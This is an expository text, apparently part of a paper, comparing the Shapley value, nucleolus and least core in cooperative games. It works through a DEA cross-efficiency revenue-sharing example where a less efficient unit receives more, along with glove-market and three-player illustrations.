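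The division (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) meets all these conditions and belongs to the least core, although it gives player 1 only a quarter of what it gives player 2. The division (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and every division in between also belong to the least core. Each pair's total determines the minimum, and how players 1 and 2 split their total of 1 doesn't affect it as long as player 1 gets at least 0.2.

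The Shapley value and the nucleolus both give (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Player 1's advantage over player 2 is 0.2 at every coalition size, so the Shapley value pays player 1 more by 0.2. The later steps of the nucleolus give players 1 and 2 each 0.4 more than they could earn alone, which is the usual way to divide a gain between two people.

The least core always contains a division that respects desirability, because it contains the nucleolus. When the core is not empty, *Fairness consideration in cooperative games* (Černý, 2021) gives a simple way to find such a division in the core. Wherever a division in the core gives a more desirable player less than a less desirable one, swapping their payments produces another division in the core. In the example, the swap turns (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5).

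### Comparing units 2 and 7 group by group

We can work out which of the two units is more desirable from the cross-efficiency scores that Wang and colleagues published, although they do not address the question themselves. Cross-efficiency scores between units from different stages are 0, so second-stage units add the same amount to a coalition whether it contains unit 2 or unit 7. Only the other five first-stage units can affect the comparison. They form 32 coalitions, including the empty one, and for each we can calculate the total of the best scores with unit 2 added and with unit 7 added.

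With a single partner, the totals under direct allocation are:

| Partner | Worth with unit 2 | Worth with unit 7 | Unit 7's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.231 | 1.075 | −0.156 |
| Unit 3 | 0.988 | 1.653 | 0.665 |
| Unit 4 | 0.897 | 1.325 | 0.428 |
| Unit 5 | 1.106 | 1.658 | 0.552 |
| Unit 6 | 1.066 | 0.769 | −0.297 |

These figures are in score units, before the scaling that makes the grand coalition worth 100. Unit 3 gives unit 2 a score of 0.823 and gets only 0.165 in return, for a total of 0.988. Unit 3 gives unit 7 a score of 0.653 but gets a perfect 1, for a total of 1.653. When the partner is unit 1, unit 2's own perfect score is enough to put it ahead of unit 7.

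Unit 1 does better with unit 2 than with unit 7, while unit 3 does better with unit 7, so neither unit 2 nor unit 7 is at least as desirable as the other. The theorems about the Shapley value and the nucleolus therefore do not apply to this pair. The Shapley value can pay unit 7 more, and the nucleolus can pay unit 2 more, without contradicting either theorem.

Unit 7 adds more than unit 2 to 20 of the 32 coalitions, and unit 2 adds more to 11. They tie on the empty coalition because each is worth 0 alone. The closest of the other comparisons is with units 1, 3 and 5 as partners, where unit 7 leads by 0.017, much more than any error from rounding the published scores to three decimals. Averaging the 32 differences as the identity requires gives unit 7 a lead of about 0.072 in score units, which scales to the published difference of 0.77.

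Counting cases is a known way to rank players. Aleandri and colleagues analyse a rule called CP-majority, which compares two players by counting how many of the coalitions containing neither would do better with each one. Unit 7 wins by 20 coalitions to 11. The rule always agrees with strict desirability where that exists, but like other majority rules it can produce cycles, in which one player beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. It also ignores the size of each lead, which the Shapley value takes into account. Both methods depend on coalitions that might never form. Aleandri and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are questionable when a coalition is implausible, but their analysis assumes that all coalitions are feasible.

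Checking desirability in a game of n players takes 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons for each pair, so Černý proposes a quicker test that compares only what each player is worth alone and what each adds to the grand coalition. Under direct allocation, units 2 and 7 are worth the same alone, but unit 7 adds 1.028 to the grand coalition and unit 2 adds 1.000. A rule that respects this weaker ranking must pay unit 7 at least as much as unit 2, but the nucleolus pays unit 2 more.

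### A fault in the design of the game

The people who run the two units might not find this satisfying. Unit 2 does the same job with less of every input, and the point of measuring efficiency was presumably to reward efficiency. Wang and colleagues cite unit 2's lower inputs and higher average score when they call the payments unexpected.

This is a fair complaint about the procedure as a whole. If the purpose is to reward efficiency, a unit that dominates another in inputs and outputs should receive more. The Shapley value guarantees this only if the dominating unit is also the more desirable one in the game, and here it is not. The scores rank unit 2 higher, and that order is lost only when they are converted into worths, so if efficiency was the goal, the fault is in the design of the game.

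Choosing a different rule does not repair it. Suppose units 2, 3 and 7 were the only ones sharing the revenue, with their scores unchanged and each still worth 0 alone. Units 2 and 3 would be worth 0.988 together, units 2 and 7 would be worth 1.267, units 3 and 7 would be worth 1.653, and all three would be worth 2.653. Unit 7 is now strictly more desirable than unit 2, since unit 3 is the only possible partner for either of them and does better with unit 7. The payments in score units are:

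| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Nucleolus | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

The Shapley value and the nucleolus both pay the less efficient unit more, and the gap is twice as large under the nucleolus. The nucleolus favours unit 2 in the published game because of the particular coalition worths in that game, and it does not favour efficient units in general.

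A designer who wants payments to be determined by efficiency has to change the coalitions' worths. The simplest way is to make a coalition's worth the sum of its members' average scores over all evaluators. Unit 2 would then add 0.90 to any coalition and unit 7 would add 0.58, so unit 2 would be strictly more desirable, and both the Shapley value and the nucleolus would pay every unit in proportion to its score. But no coalition would be worth more than its members are separately, so there would be no joint gain to divide, and the designer could share the revenue by score without using a game.

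## What the Shapley value counts as a contribution

In the revenue-sharing example, a unit's contribution to a coalition is its own best score plus any improvement in the existing members' scores. Averaging these two amounts separately over all orders of arrival splits each Shapley payment into a part for the unit's own scores and a part for raising the scores of others. Wang and colleagues do not make this split, but we can calculate it from their published scores.

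### Sharing a score between target and evaluator

Unit 3 gets a score of 1 from unit 7, 0.744 from unit 6, 0.742 from units 1 and 5, 0.725 from unit 4 and 0.165 from unit 2. Suppose only unit 7 could score it, so that the score of 1 counts only in coalitions that contain both units. In half of all orders of arrival, unit 3 arrives after unit 7 and gets credit for the 1 as its own score. In the other half, unit 7 arrives after unit 3 and gets credit for raising unit 3's score from 0 to 1. Each unit therefore gets 1/2 on average.

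If two evaluators would each give unit 3 a score of 1, the game is the same as the earlier one with one left-hand glove and two right-hand gloves. Unit 3 gets 2/3, like the owner of the left-hand glove, and each evaluator gets 1/6. With k equally good evaluators, unit 3 is credited with the score unless it arrives before all of them, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1). In that case the first evaluator to arrive is credited, and each of the k is equally likely to be first. Unit 3 therefore gets k/(k + 1) of the score and each evaluator gets 1/(k(k + 1)).

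The real evaluators give different scores, so we cut unit 3's score into slices. All six evaluators can provide the slice from 0 to 0.165, five can provide the slice from 0.165 to 0.725, and only unit 7 can provide the slice from 0.744 to 1. Because the Shapley value is additive, we can divide each slice separately and add the results. Littlechild and Owen used the same method in 1973 for aircraft that share a runway, where the most demanding aircraft determines the cost. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives a formula for their game in which the aircraft that need an extra piece of runway split its cost equally.

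Now let e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ e₃ ≥ … be the scores that any unit gets from the others, from highest to lowest, with the score after the last one set to 0. The slice between eₖ and eₖ₊₁ has k possible providers. Adding up the unit's share of every slice gives

Σ (eₖ − eₖ₊₁) × k/(k + 1) = Σ eₖ/(k(k + 1)) = e₁/2 + e₂/6 + e₃/12 + e₄/20 + …

The evaluator that gives the r-th highest score gets a share of every slice it can provide:

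Σ (eₖ − eₖ₊₁)/(k(k + 1)), summed over all k from r upwards.

Under direct allocation, we can ignore the second-stage units here because scores between the stages are 0 and it doesn't matter when those units arrive.

Unit 2 gets a score of 1 from three evaluators, and 0.823, 0.774 and 0.685 from the others. The formula gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 0.823/20 + 0.774/30 + 0.685/42 = 0.833. The best scores of all 14 units add up to 9.324, so we multiply by 100/9.324 to get a payment of 8.94. The same calculation for all seven first-stage units gives:

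| Unit | Score under its own best weights | Payment for its own scores | Payment for raising others' scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.16 | 2.28 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 8.94 | 0.33 | 9.26 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 8.05 | 1.26 | 9.32 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.27 | 0.78 | 9.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 8.28 | 1.12 | 9.40 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 2.31 | 3.83 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 6.04 | 3.99 | 10.03 |

Apart from rounding, the two parts add up to the published payment for every unit. Unit 2 gets 2.89 more than unit 7 for its own scores, but unit 7 gets 3.66 more than unit 2 for raising the scores of others, so unit 7's published payment is 0.77 higher.

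About a fifth of the first stage's revenue goes to units for the scores they give, and unit 7 gets a third of that. The largest part of unit 7's 3.99 is the 1.63 it gets for scoring unit 3, because no other evaluator gives unit 3 more than 0.744. Unit 7 gets only 0.39 for giving unit 2 a perfect score, because units 1 and 6 do the same.

The part paid for a unit's own scores can never cause a reversal like this one. A unit that dominates another in inputs and outputs scores at least as high with every evaluator that scores them both. It also gets at least as high a score from the dominated unit as it gives in return, because the dominated unit cannot score higher under anyone else's weights than under its own. When each unit's scores are ranked, the dominating unit's score is therefore at least as high at every rank. If the Shapley value still pays it less in a game built this way, the whole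 reversal comes from the payments for raising others' scores.

### Why unit 7 gives higher scores than unit 2

In the first stage, unit 2 gives five of the other six units the lowest score they get from any other unit. The exception is unit 1, which gets 0.231 from unit 2 and 0.206 from unit 4. Unit 2's scores for the others use only the second input and ignore the other two. Unit 2 makes 49 units of output from 12 of the second input, by far the best rate in the group. Unit 7, for example, makes the same output from 45 of that input, so its score from unit 2 is 12/45, or 0.267.

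Unit 7 is not the best at using any of the three inputs, and its most favourable weights count all of them. Under those weights, units 2, 3 and 5 all score 1. In DEA, an evaluator raises its own ratio by raising the output weights until some unit reaches the limit of 1. If the evaluator is still below 1, another unit must have reached the limit, so an inefficient unit always gives at least one other unit a perfect score. The four efficient units give no other unit a perfect score, while the three inefficient ones, units 1, 6 and 7, each give two or three and also earn the most for raising others' scores.

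The method for choosing among a unit's best weights widens the gap. Wang and colleagues use an aggressive rule, which picks the weights that give each target, taken separately, the lowest score. Unit 2 scores 1 under many sets of weights, so the rule can pick ones that give the targets very low scores. Unit 7 has much less choice of weights, and the scores it gives stay high even under this rule.

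### Direct and indirect contributions

Casajus and Huettner (2018), in *Decomposition of solutions and the Shapley value*, also separate a player's direct contribution from the player's effect on others, but they use only the worths of coalitions. They split the amount by which the total falls when player i leaves, v(N) − v(N without i), into the player's own payment and the change in what everyone else gets.

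In the three-player game with pairs worth 20, 30 and 40, the total falls from 42 to 40 if player 1 leaves. The Shapley value gives player 1 a payoff of 9. Players 2 and 3 get 33 between them with player 1 present and would get 40 without, so player 1's presence reduces their combined payoff by 7. Player 1's payoff of 9 minus this loss of 7 equals the 2 that player 1 adds to the total.

Any rule that always pays out exactly v(N) splits the 2 in a similar way. Casajus and Huettner prove that the Shapley value is the only one of these rules whose payments can be split again by the same method, into a direct part and an effect on the direct parts of others. *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games* (Casajus and Huettner, 2017) gives a formula for this second split. In a unanimity game, each team member's Shapley value is the team's output divided by its size,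 and the direct part is the output divided by the square of its size. If a team of two produces 20, each member gets 10, of which 5 is direct and 5 is what the partner's direct part would lose if the member left.

For units 2 and 7, their first split leads to a different conclusion from the split by scores. Unit 2 adds about 10.7 to the grand coalition, of which it gets 9.26 and the others get 1.46. Unit 7 adds about 11.0, of which it gets 10.03 and the others get 0.99. By this measure the others gain more from unit 2, although it does not raise anyone's best score in the grand coalition. They gain because the Shapley value credits them for the scores they give to unit 2.

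Coalition worths alone do not show who scored whom. Units 3 and 7 are worth 1.653 as a pair, the sum of the score of 1 that unit 7 gives and the score of 0.653 that unit 3 gives. Swapping the two scores would leave this total unchanged, so the pair's Shapley value, like any other split based only on worths, would stay the same.

### A modified value that rewards harsh scores

The modified Shapley value in the companion paper by Wang and colleagues pays a unit less for helping others score better. When a unit joins a coalition of s members, the rule replaces its ordinary contribution with this fraction:

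(the newcomer's best score) / (s + the total change in the existing members' scores)

Wang and colleagues explain that a unit which reduces the others' scores contributes a lot to the alliance. But because members keep the best score available to them, a newcomer cannot lower anyone's score once a coalition has two members. It can only lower the score of a single unit, which the paper sets at 1 when that unit is alone. In that case, the fraction is the score the newcomer gets divided by the score it gives.

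For units 2 and 7 as a pair, this would be 1/0.267 = 3.75 for unit 2 and 0.267/1 = 0.267 for unit 7, a ratio of 14 to 1. The ordinary Shapley value would pay them equally. The modified rule would also pay unit 2 more in the game with all seven first-stage units, because unit 2 receives higher scores than unit 7 and gives lower ones.

The paper's five-unit example shows how much the treatment of evaluators matters. We can calculate the ordinary Shapley value from its published scores and compare it with the modified one:

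| Unit | Average score received | Average score given | Ordinary Shapley value | Modified Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 19% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 26% | 9% |

Unit 5 receives the lowest scores but gives the highest. The ordinary Shapley value gives it the largest share, 26%, of which 17 percentage points are for raising other units' scores. The modified value gives it the smallest share. Unit 5 is also inefficient, because units 1 and 4 together, scaled down to three quarters of their size, would produce more of both outputs from less of every input.

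Neither of the companion paper's examples contains a reversal like the one between units 2 and 7. In the five-unit example, no unit dominates another. Among the 18 bank branches, only branch 15 dominates any others, namely branches 10 and 14. Branch 10 gets 1.08 million yuan, less than half of branch 15's payment.

The modified value sometimes pays a unit more than another with a higher average score. In the five-unit example, it pays unit 1 more than unit 4. Among the 18 branches, branch 15 has the highest average score from the others (0.81), but branches 8 (0.80) and 11 (0.76) get more money. Wang and colleagues note that branch 8 has the largest deposits, loans and income, but size does not explain its lead very well, because a DEA ratio stays the same if a branch doubles all its inputs and outputs. Branches 8 and 11 also give the lowest average scores, 0.34 and 0.37. Almost all of branch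 8's lead over branch 15 comes from the pairs, where giving a low score directly increases a branch's payment.

### Whether a generous evaluator deserves payment

The argument for paying unit 7 is that the group's measured worth depends on it. If unit 7 left, unit 3's best score would fall from 1 to 0.744, unit 1's from 0.378 to 0.316 and unit 6's from 0.177 to 0.164. If unit 2 left, no other unit's best score would change. A score in a pair also needs both an evaluator and a target, so it is natural to split it equally.

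This would be convincing if the scores measured something valuable, such as the price one unit would pay for another's product. A buyer who would pay 1 when the next best offer is 0.744 would then create a gain of 0.256 that nobody else can provide, and it seems fair for the buyer and seller to share it.

One could also defend the quality of unit 7's judgement. *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA* (2006), a working paper that H. P. Williams co-wrote, offers tools for identifying "maverick" units that rely on unrealistic weights. Unit 2 gives no weight to two of the three inputs, so its weights look more suspect by this standard than those of unit 7, which gives weight to all three.

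But the revenue in the example is fixed at 100, so a higher score from unit 7 does not increase it. Nor does the score reflect any effort by unit 7. If unit 7 used twice as much of every input, all the scores it receives would halve, but the same weights would still suit it best. It would give the others the same scores and, before scaling, earn the same amount for doing so. The payment depends on the proportions in which unit 7 uses its inputs, not on how much it wastes.

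The choice among best weights raises an even stronger objection. Unit 2 scores 1 under unit 7's weights, so those weights are also among unit 2's best. Unit 2 could use them without lowering its own score, and it gives lower scores to others only because the aggressive rule selects different weights for it. Under a benevolent rule that picked the highest score for each target, unit 2 would give every other unit at least as much as unit 7 does. The score it gives unit 3, for example, would rise from 0.165 to 1. Since unit 2 would also still get higher scores than unit 7, it would be at least as desirable, and the Shapley value could not give it less. Unit 7's lead therefore depends on a technical choice that neither unit made, which is a weak basis for saying that unit 7 earned it.

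Paying for evaluation also creates an incentive problem when people choose the scores themselves. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, study partners who each report what the others deserve relative to one another. They call a rule impartial if a partner's report does not affect that partner's own share. Neither the ordinary Shapley value in this game nor the modified value is impartial, because partners can raise their own pay by giving others high scores under the ordinary value and low scores under the modified one. Sharing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores received is not impartial either, since giving others low scores leaves more for the evaluator.

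De Clippel and colleagues also require a rule to follow the partners' reports whenever all the reports are compatible with a single division. No impartial rule can do this and always pay out the whole sum when there are three partners, but they construct rules that can when there are four or more. These rules split the sum into as many equal parts as there are partners and set a different partner aside for each part. The other partners' reports alone determine their shares of that part, and the partner set aside gets whatever is left.

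## How a member's payoff depends on who else is present

Wang and colleagues also attribute unit 7's larger payment to the Shapley value's sensitivity to which members are present, and they regard the nucleolus as more stable. This sensitivity would favour the nucleolus only if its payments changed less when members join or leave. We can check this by removing units and recalculating the payments under both rules from the published scores.

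### Unit 7's lead by number of partners

The gap between two players' Shapley payments is the average lead of one over the other at each coalition size, averaged again over the sizes. For units 7 and 2, only the other five first-stage units make a difference, so there are six sizes to average:

| Other first-stage units present | Unit 7's average lead (score units) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.238 |
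| 2 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.028 |

More than half of unit 7's overall lead of 0.072 over unit 2 comes from coalitions with a single partner. That partner's score depends entirely on the newcomer, because no other unit is present to score it. Unit 4, for example, gets 0.873 from unit 7 but only 0.212 from unit 2, so unit 7 adds more when unit 4 is the only partner. If unit 6 is also present, unit 4 already has a perfect score, and unit 2 adds 0.395 more than unit 7.

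The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the five coalitions with one partner together count as much as the ten with two. People in an organisation whose units never work in pairs could reasonably question why pairs should affect pay so much.

### Removing one unit at a time

Now suppose that one of the other five units leaves and the remaining six keep their published scores. We can calculate unit 7's lead over unit 2 under both rules, in score units, with a minus sign where unit 2 is ahead:

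| Unit removed | Unit 7's lead, Shapley value | Unit 7's lead, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | −0.134 |
| Unit 1 | 0.190 | 0.021 |
| Unit 3 | −0.035 | −0.265 |
| Unit 4 | 0.054 | −0.077 |
| Unit 5 | 0.023 | −0.138 |
| Unit 6 | 0.169 | 0.008 |

Wang and colleagues did not run this test. With all seven units present, the same calculation returns their published nucleolus payments to within 0.01.

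Under the Shapley value, unit 2 is ahead only if unit 3 leaves. Under the nucleolus, unit 7 is ahead if unit 1 leaves and, by a tiny margin, if unit 6 leaves. On average, one departure changes the gap by about 0.08 under the Shapley value and about 0.10 under the nucleolus, so in this example the nucleolus is at least as sensitive to the mix of members.

Removing unit 1 changes the nucleolus so much because only units 1 and 7 give unit 5 a perfect score. Without unit 1, unit 5's best score would fall to 0.686 if unit 7 left too, so the group would lose much more from unit 7's departure. Unit 7's nucleolus payment therefore rises from 0.861 to 1.016, while unit 2's stays at 0.996. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) describes the same tendency in insurance, where the nucleolus concentrates the gain on members whom no subgroup can easily replace.

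The table shows only the effect of having fewer partners. A full rerun of the method could give different results, because the scores also depend on who is present. No unit may score above 1 under any unit's weights, and unit 3 is one of the units at that limit under unit 7's weights. If unit 3 left, some of the remaining units might choose different weights.

### What a unit is worth alone

Under secondary allocation, which first splits the revenue between the stages, the Shapley value pays 10.00 to unit 2 and 10.01 to unit 7. Unit 7's lead almost disappears, although the units, their scores and the revenue are unchanged.

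The only relevant change is that a lone unit's worth rises from 0 to the lowest score the unit gets within its own stage, which is 0.685 for unit 2 and 0.267 for unit 7. The first entry in the table of averages therefore changes from 0 to −0.418, which nearly offsets the other five entries combined.

The nucleolus gives 10.68 to unit 2 and 9.24 to unit 7 under both procedures. At the nucleolus, every first-stage unit gets at least 1.8 more than it is worth alone, even under secondary allocation. The coalitions that determine the first-stage payoffs all have a satisfaction below 1.4, so the new worths of lone units do not change the payoffs of units 2 and 7.

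The nucleolus can differ between the two procedures, although Wang and colleagues present a proof that it is always the same and treat this as a general advantage. Suppose there are two organisations, A and B, and that in the first stage A makes twice as much as B from the same input. A gets a score of 1 from B, B gets 0.5 from A, and together they are worth 1.5. Under direct allocation, each is worth 0 alone, so the nucleolus gives them 0.75 each. Under secondary allocation, each is worth its only score, so the nucleolus gives A 1 and B 0.5. The proof does not account for the different values that the two procedures assign to an organisation on its own.

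### One glove too many

The glove market gives a cleaner comparison because the game changes only when someone arrives with a glove. If a pair is worth 1 and there is one left-hand glove and one right-hand glove, the Shapley value and the nucleolus both pay each owner 1/2. If another person then arrives with a second right-hand glove, the payoff to the first right-hand glove's owner falls to 1/6 under the Shapley value and to 0 under the nucleolus.

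In larger markets the difference between the rules is greater:

| Left-hand gloves | Right-hand gloves | Each right-hand owner, Shapley value | Each right-hand owner, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.456 | 0 |

If a market has one more right-hand glove than left-hand gloves, removing any one right-hand owner leaves the number of pairs unchanged. Every division in the core, including the nucleolus, therefore gives right-hand owners nothing. The Shapley value credits a right-hand owner for every order of arrival in which they find a spare left-hand glove. With 100 left-hand and 101 right-hand gloves, a given right-hand owner finds one in 45.6% of the orders, almost as often as in an evenly matched market.

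The nucleolus changes sharply here because it follows the balance of bargaining power, which shifts when one side has a surplus. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the three-glove market to contrast people's average contributions, which the Shapley value measures, with what they can insist on, which determines the core.

In *Comparing the Core and Shapley Value in an Example*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same worths for a small version of the UN Security Council. A permanent member with a veto needs the support of one of two temporary members. If there were only one temporary member, that member would in effect have a veto too, and the two would split the worth of 1 equally. Adding a second temporary member removes that veto.

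### Balanced contributions

Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that the effect of one player's presence on another follows a strict pattern under the Shapley value. If player j leaves, player i's payoff changes by exactly as much as player j's would if player i left:

φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N without j) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N without i).

In the three-player game with pairs worth 20, 30 and 40 and a grand coalition worth 42, player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 14. Without player 2, players 1 and 3 would split 30 equally, so player 2's presence lowers player 1's payoff by 6, from 15 to 9. Without player 1, players 2 and 3 would split 40 equally, so player 1's presence lowers player 2's payoff also by 6, from 20 to 14.

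In *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) call this property a statement about fairness, unlike additivity. Only the Shapley value satisfies both this property and the requirement to pay out exactly v(N). The payoffs in the two-player games fix the differences in the three-player game, so player 2 must get 20 − 15 = 5 more than player 1, and player 3 must get 20 − 10 = 10 more than player 1. Since the payoffs add up to 42, player 1 gets 9. The same steps lead from three players to four, and so on.

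The nucleolus does not have this property. It gives 4 to player 1 and 14 to player 2, so player 2's presence lowers player 1's payoff by 11, while player 1's presence lowers player 2's payoff by only 6.

*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) uses balanced contributions to value a group by removing its members one by one and adding up the payoff each has in the game just before it leaves. For players 1 and 2, the Shapley value gives 9 + 20 = 29 if player 1 leaves first and 14 + 15 = 29 if player 2 does. With the nucleolus, the total depends on the order and is 24 in the first case and 29 in the second.

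Balanced contributions also help explain the removal test. Units 3 and 7 each add 0.121 score units to the other's Shapley payment by being present, while units 2 and 3 add only 0.015 to each other's. When unit 3 leaves, unit 7 therefore loses much more than unit 2 and falls behind it.

In *Axiomatizations of the Values for TU Games Using the Balanced Cycle Contributions Property*, Kamijo and Kongo (2009) interpret the property as a balance of claims, in which each player claims credit for what others gain from that player's presence. They doubt that claims would balance between every two people in a large society. Their weaker condition places all the players in a circle and requires only that the total claims against neighbours on one side equal the total claims against neighbours on the other. An equal split also meets this condition.

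### Departures that change nothing

In *Whose deletion does not affect your payoff?*, Kamijo and Kongo (2012) use the weaker condition to compare rules by which players can leave without changing anyone else's payoff. Under the Shapley value, these are null players, who add nothing to any coalition. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) credit this observation to Derks and Haller in *Preserving or removing special players*.

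Under an equal split, a null player's departure changes the others' payoffs because fewer people share the same total. A "proportional" player, who adds exactly the average worth per member to every coalition, can leave without affecting the others' payoffs. If two members are worth 20 together, a proportional player raises the total to 30, so the average is 10 with or without that player.

When a null player leaves, everyone else's payoff stays the same in any game. A player who is not null can also leave without changing the payoffs of some of the others. For instance, a second-stage unit earns its own payment, but its departure would not change any first-stage unit's Shapley payment before scaling, because it neither gives scores to the first stage nor gets any from it.

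### When other players become more productive

A player's payoff can also change when the membership stays the same but the others earn more. Dehez and Pacini (2025), in *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games*, note that a player's Shapley value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. The nucleolus can also depend on what the other players contribute.

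Suppose players 2 and 3 in the running example find a way to earn 10 more whenever they work together. Their pair is now worth 50, and the grand coalition is worth 52. Player 1 still adds as much to each coalition as before, including 2 to the pair.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value before | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| Shapley value after | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| Nucleolus before | 4 | 14 | 24 |
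| Nucleolus after | 1 | 20.5 | 30.5 |

The Shapley value splits the extra 10 between the two players who produce it. Under the nucleolus, those two get 13 more between them and player 1 loses 3. The game now has a core, in which player 1 can get at most 2. If player 1 still got the old payoff of 4, players 2 and 3 would get less than they could earn as a pair. By this standard, what other members do affects a player's payoff more under the nucleolus than under the Shapley value.

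### Applying a rule again after someone leaves

Both rules meet a requirement called consistency. Suppose the players agree on a division, one of them takes the agreed payment and leaves, and the rest apply the same rule to what remains. A consistent rule pays them the same as before. Whether a rule does this depends on what we assume the remaining players can earn, and that assumption defines a "reduced game".

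In the version that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed in 1989, a coalition can still use the departed player's contribution. It pays that player what the rule would give if the coalition and the departed player were the only ones in the game. If player 1 leaves the original running example with the Shapley payoff of 9, the reduced game has these worths:

- Player 2 alone is worth 20 − 10 = 10.
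- Player 3 alone is worth 30 − 15 = 15.
- Players 2 and 3 together are worth 42 − 9 = 33.

Players 2 and 3 can earn 8 more together than separately. Splitting this equally gives them 14 and 19, their original Shapley payoffs.

In Morton Davis and Michael Maschler's 1965 version, the departed player still receives its payoff from the original division. Any smaller coalition can either pay that amount to use the departed player's contribution or do without it. If player 1 leaves with the nucleolus payoff of 4, player 2 alone is worth 20 − 4 = 16, player 3 alone is worth 30 − 4 = 26, and the two together have 42 − 4 = 38. This is 4 less than 16 + 26, so each gets 2 less than its worth alone, which leaves them with 14 and 24, as before.

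The Shapley value and the nucleolus each fail the test that the other passes. If player 1 leaves with 9 under the Davis–Maschler version, the Shapley value pays the other two players 11.5 and 21.5 instead of their original 14 and 19. If player 1 leaves with 4 under the Hart–Mas-Colell version, the nucleolus pays them 16.5 and 21.5 instead of their original 14 and 24.

Casajus and colleagues report that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets the Hart–Mas-Colell requirement and splits the gain equally in two-player games. Iñarra and colleagues give Sobolev's corresponding 1975 theorem, which states that the nucleolus is the only rule that meets the Davis–Maschler requirement and two basic conditions. The conditions are that payoffs do not depend on players' names, and that payoffs adjust correspondingly when the unit of money changes or players receive fixed sums from outside.

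Consistency does not guarantee, however, that payoffs stay the same when a member actually leaves. In the three-glove market, the nucleolus pays each right-hand owner 0. In the Davis–Maschler game, a right-hand owner who leaves with that payoff leaves the glove behind, and the left-hand owner can use it for free to make a pair alone, so the other right-hand owner still gets 0. If the departing owner took the glove, the nucleolus would give the remaining two owners 1/2 each.

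### Players who form groups

Besides joining and leaving one at a time, players can form lasting groups, such as trade unions or alliances of parties. Two extensions of the Shapley value deal with this case.

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze's value of 1974 treats each group as a separate game. Members share what their own group can earn, according to the Shapley value of that smaller game, and nothing passes between groups. Guillermo Owen's value of 1977 still divides the full v(N), but counts only the orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. For the running example, the two give:

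| Groups | Aumann–Drèze value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3} | (10, 10, 0) | (13, 18, 11) |
| {1,3} and {2} | (15, 0, 15) | (13, 6, 23) |
| {2,3} and {1} | (0, 20, 20) | (1, 18, 23) |

The ordinary Shapley value gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 9, 14 and 19. When players 1 and 2 form a group, Owen's value raises their total from 23 to 31, because player 3 can no longer work with one of them against the other. *The Shapley group value* (2014) gets the same 31 by treating the group as a single player and computing that player's Shapley value. Owen's value also divides the 31 between players 1 and 2.

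The Aumann–Drèze value makes sense when the groups actually work separately, but it requires us to know which groups will form. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) describes a transport network in which three players earn 6 together but can earn 7 by splitting up. Either player 1 works alone and players 2 and 3 work together, or players 1 and 2 work together and player 3 works alone. The Aumann–Drèze value gives player 1 a payoff of 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, and since both splits earn 7, the total gives no reason to prefer either.

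Secondary allocation groups units by stage. Units from different stages never change each other's scores, so this grouping would not affect the Shapley payments if the worths stayed the same. Both the Aumann–Drèze value and Owen's value would still pay 9.26 to unit 2 and 10.03 to unit 7. Secondary allocation changes these payments to 10.00 and 10.01 only because it gives lone units a different worth.

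## What the nucleolus and the least core protect

The nucleolus pays 10.68 to unit 2 and 9.24 to unit 7. This order depends on what the members of each coalition would be worth without everyone else, not on efficiency as such. We can follow the calculation using the first-stage scores that Wang and colleagues published. The whole first stage is worth 5.252 in score units, and a score of 1 corresponds to about 10.72 of the revenue.

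### Three coalitions that fix unit 2's payment

At the nucleolus, three coalitions have the lowest satisfaction:

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| All units except 2 | 4.252 |
| {2,4,6} | 2.164 |
| {1,2,3,5,7} | 4.075 |
| Total | 10.491 |

Every unit belongs to exactly two of these coalitions, so the payments to the three coalitions always add up to twice 5.252, or 10.504. That is 0.013 more than the coalitions' combined worth, so the lowest satisfaction cannot exceed a third of 0.013, or 0.0043, and the nucleolus reaches this limit.

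*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) applies the same argument to a four-player game worth 10. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6 together, and player 4 is worth 0 alone. This leaves 4 to divide between these two coalitions, so the lowest satisfaction cannot exceed 2.

Under secondary allocation, where the first stage is a game of its own, every division in the least core therefore gives each of the three coalitions exactly 0.0043 more than its worth. The six units other than unit 2 get 4.256 between them, and unit 2 gets the remaining 0.996, which is 10.68 of the revenue.

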